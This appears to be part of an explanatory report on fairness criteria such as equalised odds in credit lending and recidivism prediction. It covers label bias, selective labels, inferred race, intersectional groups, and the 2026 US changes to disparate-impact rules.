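| 90% | 200 | +52.5 | 29% | +10.5 |
| 75% | 200 | +18.75 | 52% | +14.25 |
| 60% | 300 | −15 | 81% | +9.75 |
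| 40% | 300 | −60 | 100% | −8.25 |

With no fairness rule, the lender stops after the first row. The effect of equal opportunity depends on how often repayers in the other group get loans. If that rate is also 29%, nothing changes. If the shared rate is 52%, the disadvantaged group does better than with no rule. At 81%, its average score still rises, but by less than with no rule, which Liu and colleagues call "relative harm". At 100%, the average falls, which they call "active harm".

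Outcomes for individual borrowers vary widely around these averages. Even at the best point in the table, 70 of the 400 borrowers default and lose 150 points each.

The relative size of the groups matters because the lender chooses the shared rate that costs it least. If the disadvantaged group is small, that rate will be close to the one that suits the majority, even if it suits the minority badly. Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity and demographic parity can each cause active harm in this way. Maximising profit without either constraint does not cause active harm as long as the lender's loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repayment, is greater than the borrower's.

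Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when its members differ greatly in risk. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 700 have a 10% chance. The lender approves the 300, who include 80% of the group's repayers. In an advantaged group of 1,000, 400 people have a 90% chance and 600 have a 70% chance. The lender approves the 400, who include 46% of that group's repayers. The advantaged group therefore gets more loans but has the lower true positive rate. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise the rates is to cut the disadvantaged group's loans from 300 to about 172, refusing about 128 people who each have a 95% chance of repaying.

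### What happened in the simulations

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the FICO data for Black and white people. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people. Equal opportunity did not lower it, but changed it by roughly the same amount as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repayment earned, neither criterion lowered their average score. Such a lender needs a 91% chance of repayment, so it refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, and a fairness rule can help more of them.

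Errors in the scores have a similar effect. If a lender systematically underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends too little to that group, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. Supporters of equal opportunity can therefore object that the simulation took the FICO scores and recorded defaults as given.

Liu and colleagues' model covers a single round of lending and leaves out full equalised odds. It also counts no direct harm from being refused a loan, so a family that cannot buy a car to get to work is treated as unaffected. They note that a lender could add this harm to the model, which would make wider lending look better.

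Ramnarayan (2018) argues in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* that equal false negative rates can hide unequal harm, because a given sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the benefit of a loan were inversely proportional to income, refusing an applicant who would have repaid would do three times as much harm to someone earning 20,000 as to someone earning 60,000. Equalising the harm would then mean wrongly refusing the lower earners only a third as often. Ramnarayan proposes weighting mistakes by income to reflect this difference. But a default may also hurt a poor borrower more, so a full calculation would have to weight wrong approvals as well, which could favour more cautious lending.

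Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender that can predict the effects of its loans should pursue good outcomes directly. The lender would decide how much profit to give up, then set the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most within that budget. In the table above, it would lend to everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, at a cost of 50 units. The rule does not use the other group's error rates. It needs reliable predictions of how loans affect borrowers, which few lenders have. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes learning these effects from past records, such as those of how much borrowers later saved.

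### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

If loans change borrowers, they also change the lender's future customers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that a fairer policy can therefore end up costing the lender less.

The argument concerns applicants just below the break-even point, for whom the expected profit on a second loan can make up for the expected loss on the first. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit from a borrower who repays and loses 5 on one who defaults, so it breaks even at an 83% chance of repayment. Lending to someone with an 80% chance loses 0.2 units on average. If the borrower repays and this raises their chance to 88%, a second loan earns 0.28 on average. If they default, their score drops and the lender refuses them next time, so it loses nothing more. Since the borrower has an 80% chance of reaching the second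 loan, that round is worth 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.224, slightly more than the loss in the first. For someone with a 75% chance, the first loan loses 0.5 on average, and a similar improvement would bring them only to about the break-even point, so a second loan would recover nothing.

The main theorem uses a "Rawlsian" measure of fairness, which judges a policy by how it treats the worst-off group and never requires refusing more people in any group. The theorem applies if lending to members of the disadvantaged group who are at the break-even point makes them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. For a lender that counts only profits and losses on the loans it makes, this means that repaying a loan must improve the borrower's chance of repaying again. If the condition holds, ignoring fairness or giving it very little weight is a mistake even from the lender's point of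 view. Some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them.

By contrast, equal opportunity and equalised odds require equality between groups, which a lender can achieve by refusing more people in the advantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues call such measures "egalitarian" and need two more conditions for them. The lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must outweigh its loss on the advantaged group, and the policy must not go so far that the disadvantaged group becomes the advantaged one.

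Valdrighi and colleagues used FICO data to simulate lending to 500,000 applicants, 12% of them Black and the rest white. They measured unfairness by refusal rates instead of error rates, so they did not test equal opportunity itself. Under the egalitarian measure, the score that white applicants needed rose from about 600 to 700 as the lender gave fairness more weight. The lender lost more on this large group than it gained on the small one, and it did best by ignoring fairness. Under the Rawlsian measure, it did better with a lower threshold for Black applicants. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, any policy that gave fairness too little weight to lower that threshold from about 655 to about 580 was worse than some fairer policy.

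Several assumptions favour the result. The model compares policies only after borrowers' scores have changed, so it leaves out the lender's losses on the first round of loans. Those losses are tiny for applicants very close to the break-even point, but they grow as the threshold falls. The model also has only one lender. In a competitive market, a borrower who builds up a good record with one bank may take the next loan from another, and the first bank would have paid for an improvement that benefits its rival. The simulation also lowers an applicant's score by 50 points after a refusal. Liu and colleagues assumed no change, noting that a refused application affects a real score much less than a default does.

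Borrowers are also not necessarily better off when the lender saves money. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which defaults lower scores and nothing raises them. Lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy on average, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate because it could correctly refuse people whom its own loans had pushed into default. The policy did not raise the lender's profits, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have shown an improvement despite the harm to borrowers.

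## Whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted

Tests of equalised odds treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but the record can be wrong. A defendant who commits a burglary and escapes arrest appears in a court's data as someone who did not reoffend. If such errors are more common in one group than another, the data have label bias. Other outcomes are missing altogether, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

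### Equal error rates on arrests, unequal on offences

Courts want to know who will reoffend, but recidivism tools predict who will be rearrested. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and 400 in each group reoffend. Police patrol group A's neighbourhoods heavily and arrest all 400 reoffenders, but they arrest only 200 in group B. In both groups, a tool gives a high-risk rating to 70% of the people who are rearrested and 20% of those who are not, so it satisfies equalised odds.

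Of the 800 people in group B with no new arrest, 200 reoffended. The tool's true error rates depend on how it rates those 200.

| | Group A | Group B, if 70% of the uncaught reoffenders rate as high risk | Group B, if 20% of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, from arrests | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate, from arrests | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate, from offences | 20% | 3.3% | 20% |
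| True positive rate, from offences | 70% | 70% | 45% |

If the uncaught reoffenders resemble the ones police caught, they account for 140 of the 160 high-risk ratings among those 800 people. That leaves only 20 of B's 600 genuine non-reoffenders rated high-risk, compared with 120 of A's 600. If the uncaught reoffenders instead resemble the genuine non-reoffenders, the false positive rates match, but the tool misses far more of B's reoffenders. In both cases, the tool is harsher on group A. Both error rates would still not be equal if the share of uncaught reoffenders rated high-risk were anywhere between 20% and 70%.

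Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, want the gap between groups in a tool's decisions to be no larger than the gap in what the decision maker cares about, such as offending. By McNamara's formula, equalised odds achieves this if the recorded outcomes are accurate. In the example, the groups offend equally often, but 40% of group A and 30% of group B get a high-risk rating, so the tool has created a difference between them.

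Someone who believes that the groups do not really differ should, by the same reasoning, prefer demographic parity. Yeom and Tschantz consider both assumptions unrealistic and propose an intermediate test that includes an adjustable figure for how biased the record is. Users of the test must choose that figure without seeing the true outcomes.

### Calibration and single thresholds depend on the same record

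Switching to another criterion does not avoid the problem. In the example, a person with a 60% chance of reoffending has a 60% chance of rearrest in group A but only 30% in group B, so a score that accurately predicts rearrest would be 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second. A court with a single threshold of 0.5 would detain the person from group A and release the person from group B, although both are equally likely to reoffend.

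Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, measured how little label bias it takes to change the result of a calibration test. COMPAS passed their test of calibration by race, but it would have failed if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without an arrest. When they spread the uncaught reoffenders more evenly across scores, 30 were enough. A tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but that bias would disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

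They then asked whether ProPublica's gap in error rates would vanish if Black and white defendants in Broward County really reoffended equally often. They assumed that the data captured all reoffending by Black defendants but missed enough white reoffenders, 12% of all white defendants, to make the two rates equal. Since nobody knows who those people would be, they calculated the range of possible error rates. Applied to ProPublica's counts, their formulas give these results:

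| | Black defendants | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |

Both gaps remain wherever the true figures lie within these ranges, and in most cases they are wider than the gaps ProPublica reported. This weakens the defence that unequal error rates in COMPAS merely reflect unequal reoffending, because the error rates would still be unequal if the recorded difference in reoffending came entirely from policing.

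Adjusting a model using flawed records may still be better than not adjusting it. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tested two methods that aim for equal opportunity on recorded arrests. Both could have produced equal error rates on actual offences if somewhat more than 8% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, whereas an unadjusted model could not have done so even if 20% had. This result depends on the assumption that the records miss more offending by white people.

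### Which offences the records distort most

That assumption has the most support for drug crimes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to face arrest for it. Patrol patterns matter for other minor offences too. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding. Police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after the researchers allowed for how much people sped.

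Many researchers therefore prefer to predict arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a serious assault than for drug possession. The racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe in surveys also roughly matches the mix in arrest data. Several studies have found that police are no more likely to arrest Black violent offenders than white ones.

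*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this argument on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender. The table gives the share that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
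| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, unlike drugs, Black offenders are less likely than white offenders to be arrested. Much of this difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and within each area the rates were similar for both races. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. A tool trained on the whole state's arrests would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of people from Memphis, many of them Black.

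Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. When the researchers adjusted for details such as the weapon, the injury and the area, the racial difference nearly disappeared for assaults, and its direction depended on which crimes were in the sample. The data also leave out unreported crimes, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent incidents to the police.

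Predicting arrests for violent crimes therefore avoids the clearest source of racial bias, but some violent crimes are less likely than others to lead to an arrest. For example, few rapes do, so a tool will tend to rate sex offenders as safer than they are. Arrests for violent crimes are also rare, which leaves fewer cases to train the tool on.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalised odds would push institutions to collect better data. But when arrests are a biased record of offending, extra data can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of offending worse.

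Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with identical arrest records, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, yet more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will therefore give the less dangerous person the higher risk score.

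They proved that, in linear models of this kind, leaving out a feature improves predictions of offending if, among people who are alike on the other features, that feature is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. They illustrated the problem with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, using real arrests but simulated offences. A model with only age and past arrests ranked offenders better than one that also included the neighbourhood, provided the neighbourhood had little effect on offending.

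Nobody can check the rule from arrest data alone, because a developer can measure how a feature relates to arrests but has to assume how it relates to offending.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even an accurate record covers only some people. Courts have the same problem as lenders, because a defendant in jail has little chance to commit the offence the court is trying to predict. An auditor who calculates error rates from the remaining cases may get them wrong, particularly if past decision makers treated the groups differently.

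Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 400 have a 90% chance of repaying and 600 have a 60% chance. A new model approves only the 400 strong applicants in each group. It therefore approves 360 of the 720 people in each group who would repay, a true positive rate of 50%.

The auditor can test the model only on past borrowers. Loan officers used to approve everyone in group A, but in group B they approved the strong applicants and only 100 of the weaker ones.

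| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 720 | 720 |
| Of these, people with a past loan | 720 | 420 |
| Repayers whom the new model approves | 360 | 360 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate among past borrowers | 50% | 86% |

The model seems to favour group B because most of the group B repayers it would refuse never got a loan. To equalise the measured rates at 86%, the lender could approve about 71% of group A's weaker applicants. The true rates would then be 86% in group A and 50% in group B, which would restore the loan officers' preference for group A.

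Kallus and Zhou call this "residual unfairness". In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), they prove that a past policy's prejudices can carry over into a new policy adjusted for fairness. The direction of the error depends on the scores of the missing people. In the example, the missing repayers in group B had lower scores than those with loans, so the measured rate was too high.

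### Counterfactual equalised odds

Some datasets cause a different distortion by counting people who were in jail as not having reoffended. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would reoffend if released. In each group, a tool rates 280 of those 400 and 120 of the other 600 as high-risk. Judges detain half of group A's high-risk defendants, including 140 who would have reoffended, and release everyone in group B.

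Those 140 people now count as non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating. Group A's measured false positive rate rises from 20% to 35% (260 of 740), and its measured true positive rate falls from 70% to 54% (140 of 260). The tool looks biased against group A because detention prevented some of the crimes the tool predicted.

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) corrects the definition with counterfactual equalised odds, which replaces the observed outcome Y with Y⁰, the outcome that would follow without the intervention. For a bail decision, Y⁰ is 1 if the defendant would reoffend if released. The two equations for equalised odds are otherwise unchanged. The tool in the example satisfies the revised equations, at 20% and 70%, whatever the judges do. The paper also describes a post-processing method that aims to satisfy them approximately, with a separate tolerance for the gap in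 each error rate.

Nobody observes Y⁰ for people in jail, so an auditor has to estimate it from people whom judges released. These estimates usually rest on several assumptions. A released defendant's recorded outcome must be the same as Y⁰, which fails if, for instance, some people counted as released first spent months in jail. Detained and released people with the same recorded features must also be equally likely to reoffend if released. This assumption fails if a judge detains someone for making threats in court and the data do not mention the threats. Finally, every kind of defendant must have some chance of release, or some detained people will have no similar released defendants to be compared with.

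The last assumption is a particular problem for a lender that never approves anyone below a fixed score. The lender could lend to a small random sample of those applicants and see who repays, though some would default. Courts cannot release dangerous people as an experiment, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random. Researchers can therefore use the defendants whom lenient judges release to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They cannot use this method for people whom every judge would detain.

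Counterfactual equalised odds also does not correct label bias. If police would catch every reoffender in one group but only half of those in another, an estimate of Y⁰ based on arrests has the same error as the original record.

### Is the cost of fairness in COMPAS overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that critics overstate the loss from imposing fairness, because a model that becomes worse at predicting arrests may be no worse at predicting crimes. They trained models on the Broward County data and used Fairlearn to search for versions that met a fairness constraint. In their main results, which use demographic parity, the constraint reduced accuracy from 76% to 53% for Black defendants and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. They repeated the analysis with equalised odds and describe the results as equivalent, but accuracy fell much less for Black defendants, from 74% to 69%, and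 rose from 80% to 82% for everyone else.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that the data they used at this stage do not identify who reoffended, so "accuracy" in these figures seems to mean agreement with COMPAS's own ratings rather than correct prediction of rearrest. A model that corrected COMPAS's mistakes would lose accuracy by this measure.

They then tested the models on follow-up data that do record rearrests. The article first defines "positive" as high risk, but its discussion of these results treats low risk as positive. The counts fit the second reading, because under it 42% of Black defendants and 29% of the others had a new arrest, which is close to the rates in Barenstein's corrected data. The table avoids the terms "positive" and "negative".

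| | People | Before demographic parity | After | Before equalised odds | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no rearrest, high-risk rating | 359 | 63 | 2 | 96 | 27 |
| Black, rearrest, low-risk rating | 262 | 107 | 250 | 62 | 133 |
| Others, no rearrest, high-risk rating | 444 | 27 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Others, rearrest, low-risk rating | 179 | 124 | 171 | 89 | 128 |
| All errors | 1,244 | 321 | 424 | 292 | 300 |

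The demographic parity model reaches near-equal rates by rating all but 23 of the 1,244 people as low risk. Very few people who were not rearrested get a high-risk rating as a result, but the model also misses 421 of the 441 people who were. It is barely more accurate than rating everyone as low risk, which would produce 441 errors.

The equalised-odds results support the article's conclusion better, since total errors rise by only 8. However, the constrained model gives about half as many high-risk ratings as the model it replaces. It makes 102 fewer mistakes about people who were not rearrested and 110 more about people who were. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A court could make a similar trade without any fairness constraint by raising its threshold for a high-risk rating. To isolate the effect of the fairness constraint, the comparison would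 have to hold the number of high-risk ratings fixed, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues did in their 2017 estimates.

The constrained model also falls well short of equalised odds on rearrests. Its false positive rates are 7.5% for Black defendants and 2.7% for the others, and its true positive rates are 49% and 28%. This is probably because the constraint applied to COMPAS ratings instead of rearrests.

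Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond to concerns about extra errors by arguing that the adjustment offsets racial bias in arrests. This cannot be confirmed from their follow-up data, which also record only arrests. The right correction also depends on the kind of bias. If police overlook more crimes by white people, the remedy is to raise the estimated risk of white defendants. That bias would not mean that Black defendants with a new arrest were innocent. Rating them low-risk would be correct only if the arrests were false or concerned offences too minor to justify detention, such as drug possession.

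That last possibility is serious because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think courts should care about violent crime, while COMPAS predicts arrests of many kinds. But their clearest evidence of biased arrests concerns drugs. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues found that reported robberies and assaults led to arrest less often when the offender was Black. The 2017 estimates counted only arrests for violent crime, so bias in drug arrests is not enough to dismiss those estimates.

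The article also describes an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of US mortgage applications, in which the recorded outcome was the lender's past decision. A fairness adjustment increased approvals of Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and more than quadrupled the false positive rate. In this study, a "false positive" was an applicant whom the model approved but the lender had refused. Without repayment records, nobody can tell how many of those applicants would have defaulted and how many the lender had been wrong to refuse.

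## Group data, overlapping groups and the law

Even if the recorded outcomes are reliable, an auditor needs to know each person's group to compare error rates, and US lenders are not allowed to ask for this information for many kinds of loan. A lender that wants to equalise error rates usually needs a separate threshold for each group, which US law generally treats as discrimination when the groups are defined by race or sex.

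### When US lenders may record race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applies the Act through rules called Regulation B. These rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race or sex, with exceptions that matter for measuring error rates by group.

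| Loan | May the lender ask about race? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage on the borrower's main home | It must ask, but the applicant may decline to answer |
| Small-business loan | Many lenders will have to ask about the owners |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | Only for a self-test or certain special credit programmes |

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars lenders from using race data from a self-test, a lender's own check for discrimination, to judge anyone's creditworthiness. The small-business requirement comes from a 2010 law, and lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the CFPB's rule.

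Researchers can use the public mortgage data to compare approval rates between races, but not error rates, because the data end with the lender's decision and do not show who repaid.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

For other loans, auditors often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

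P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.6), or 73%. This calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

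Mistakes in inferring people's groups can shrink or inflate the measured gap. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the 800 repayers in group A and 60% of the 200 in group B.

| Labels the auditor uses | Approved in "A" | Approved in "B" | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 10% of A and 30% of B mislabelled at random | 78% | 67% | 11 points |
| Only the half of B in segregated areas labelled B | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

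Random mistakes in inferring people's groups mix the two groups, so the measured gap shrinks. The last row assumes the lender approves 40% of B's repayers in segregated areas and 80% of those elsewhere. The inference counts only B's repayers in segregated areas, who fare worst, as B and everyone else as A, which doubles the measured gap.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with mortgage data that included applicants' race. When they assigned each person to a single race, the measured gap in approval rates was generally too large, and its size depended heavily on the confidence required to assign someone. Counting a person with an estimated 73% chance of being Black as 0.73 of a Black applicant tended to make the gap too small. A lender that also sells mortgages can check its inferences against customers who reported their race, though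 mortgage applicants may differ from people who want a car loan.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, rejects inferring race. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* calls such techniques "dodgy" and cites a complaint about high error rates for racial minorities. The example shows that the complaint has some merit. But most lenders have to infer race because federal rules stop them from asking about it. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still use inferred race to check their own compliance, but the CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

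### Equal by race and by sex, unequal for Black women

Even with perfect data, someone has to choose which groups to compare. In this example, each combination of race and sex contains 100 repayers and 100 defaulters. Each cell gives the share of repayers approved, followed by the share of defaulters approved.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90%, 30% | 50%, 10% | 70%, 20% |
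| White | 50%, 10% | 90%, 30% | 70%, 20% |
| Black and white together | 70%, 20% | 70%, 20% | 70%, 20% |

A lender can satisfy equalised odds by race and by sex separately, yet be far more likely to refuse a Black woman who would repay than a Black man or a white woman who would also repay. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

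Checking error rates for every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 full combinations. Including groups defined by only some of the characteristics, such as "women over 60", raises the total to 59,048. Many of these groups would contain too few people for a reliable error rate, and some would show large gaps by chance.

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by weighting each gap by the group's size. For false positives, their condition is

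α × |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate| ≤ γ

where α is the share of all people who belong to the group and have the negative outcome, and γ is the tolerance. The weighting prevents noise in tiny groups from dominating the audit. It also permits serious mistreatment of them: if γ is 0.001, a group that makes up one person in a thousand can have any false positive rate at all.

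The search is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation is equivalent to "weak agnostic learning", finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance when no available rule fits the data perfectly. In the worst case this is intractable even for groups defined by simple lists of characteristics. Auditors can instead use an ordinary learning algorithm to look for groups in which the lender often refuses people who would repay. They can confirm any gap it finds on fresh data, but a badly treated group may still exist even if the algorithm finds none.

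The same paper turns the search into a training method. One algorithm proposes a model, another searches for the group it treats worst, and the first then adjusts the model. The final system picks at random among the models produced during training, so the objections to lotteries in post-processing also apply here.

Stewart (2022) proved a more basic limit in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*: removing certain kinds of bias for one way of grouping people can make it impossible to remove them for another, and tolerating small gaps does not always help. He also proved that a system can meet fairness conditions for two separate groupings but fail them for combinations of the two, as the lender in the table does.

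The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how such a limit can arise. If men and women repay equally often but older people repay more often than younger ones, an imperfect score can be both calibrated and equal in its average errors across sexes, but not across age groups. In an extreme case for yes-or-no decisions, if a lender approves some people who would repay and refuses others, the true positive rate is 100% among the people it approved and zero among those it refused.

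Despite these results, equalised odds can still be useful for race, sex or their combinations, because nobody thinks that "repayers this lender refused" is a group with a claim to equal treatment. But no useful system can pass for every possible division, so an auditor must defend the choice of groups on moral or legal grounds.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

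Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 620 from everyone, and so refuses a larger share of Black repayers than of white repayers. It could equalise the true positive rates by lowering the threshold for Black applicants to 580. It would then refuse a white applicant with a score of 600 but lend to a Black applicant with the same score. The separate thresholds would reduce disparate impact by treating applicants differently according to race, which is disparate treatment.

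Regulation B leaves little room for separate score cut-offs for each group. A credit-scoring system may use age as a variable, provided it does not count against an elderly applicant, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. This restricts supporters of a single risk threshold as well as supporters of equalised odds, because it also rules out the most profitable policy in the FICO study by Hardt and colleagues, which set a different cut-off score for each race so that everyone faced the same risk threshold.

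Equal error rates are not the legal test for disparate impact. Investigators have more often compared rates of approval or hiring, sometimes using a rule of thumb from employment law that a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign. The lender in the report's first example satisfied equalised odds exactly but approved 68% of group A and 50% of group B. Its ratio of 0.74 would fail that check, although the lender could still defend its policy.

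Until July 2026, Regulation B described when a lender could keep a policy with unequal effects. The policy had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The existence of an equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups therefore undermines the lender's defence.

### The 2026 changes to US lending rules

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for that test. Lenders still break the law if they design or apply neutral criteria as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

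Under the old text, the redlining lender described earlier, which scored applicants only by neighbourhood, would have had to explain why it ignored income and credit history, which predicted repayment better and narrowed the gap in error rates. Under the new text, a challenger has to show that the lender scored by neighbourhood in order to disadvantage minority applicants.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB reads this phrase as referring to intent. The Supreme Court has allowed impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as a ban on making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that in 2015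 the Supreme Court allowed impact claims under a housing provision that does not mention effects. The CFPB replies that nearby provisions of the housing law imply such claims and that ECOA has no equivalent.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though with little discussion, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

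The CFPB worries that lenders will adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race in order to avoid liability, and that the risk of claims discourages new models that could extend credit. Opponents answer that the CFPB gave no examples of such balancing, and that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. A model can unintentionally use a stand-in for race, and a ban on intentional proxies would not cover it.

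The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders reserve some loans for groups that would otherwise go without credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. These programmes had been the main lawful way for a US lender to take group membership into account in a lending decision. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), nearly 58,000 people bought homes between 2022 and 2024 through programmes backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies.

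The Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, together with a group of community organisations and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB adopted it improperly, after only 30 days for public comment. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027 and predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court.

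The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) describes the complaint in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The complaint challenges the same three changes: the end of the effects test, the limits on special credit programmes, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. A test of equalised odds cannot detect such discouragement.

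The FTC went further and voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) dates the decision to 7 August 2026. The FTC also loosened some obligations from earlier settlements with car dealers that rested on statistical evidence of impact. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims under ECOA.

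The FTC's first reason is that Congress never authorised it to bring impact claims. Its second, independent reason is that such claims push businesses into making decisions by race, and here it quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's view that impact rules put "a racial thumb on the scales". The statement by its own terms binds neither the FTC nor the public, so private plaintiffs and states can still argue that ECOA covers impact.

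### Where impact claims survive

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted rules explaining how these claims work under its Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that its automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. That case relied on state consumer-protection law as well as ECOA.

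The CFPB acknowledges it has no authority over these other laws, and the FTC says its policy does not override them. A lender operating nationwide therefore still has reason to measure gaps. But neither the New Jersey rules nor federal housing law makes equalised odds the standard, so a lender cannot assume that equal error rates will protect it.

### Criminal justice and the Constitution

Courts and prisons are public bodies, so the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies directly to their decisions. A government policy that classifies people by race must serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. Separate risk thresholds for Black and white defendants would have to pass that test, even if they were meant to equalise error rates.

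The constitutional guarantee of equal protection gives little help to a defendant who objects to unequal false positive rates. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a challenger must show a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal effects. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS would therefore not be enough to win such a case.

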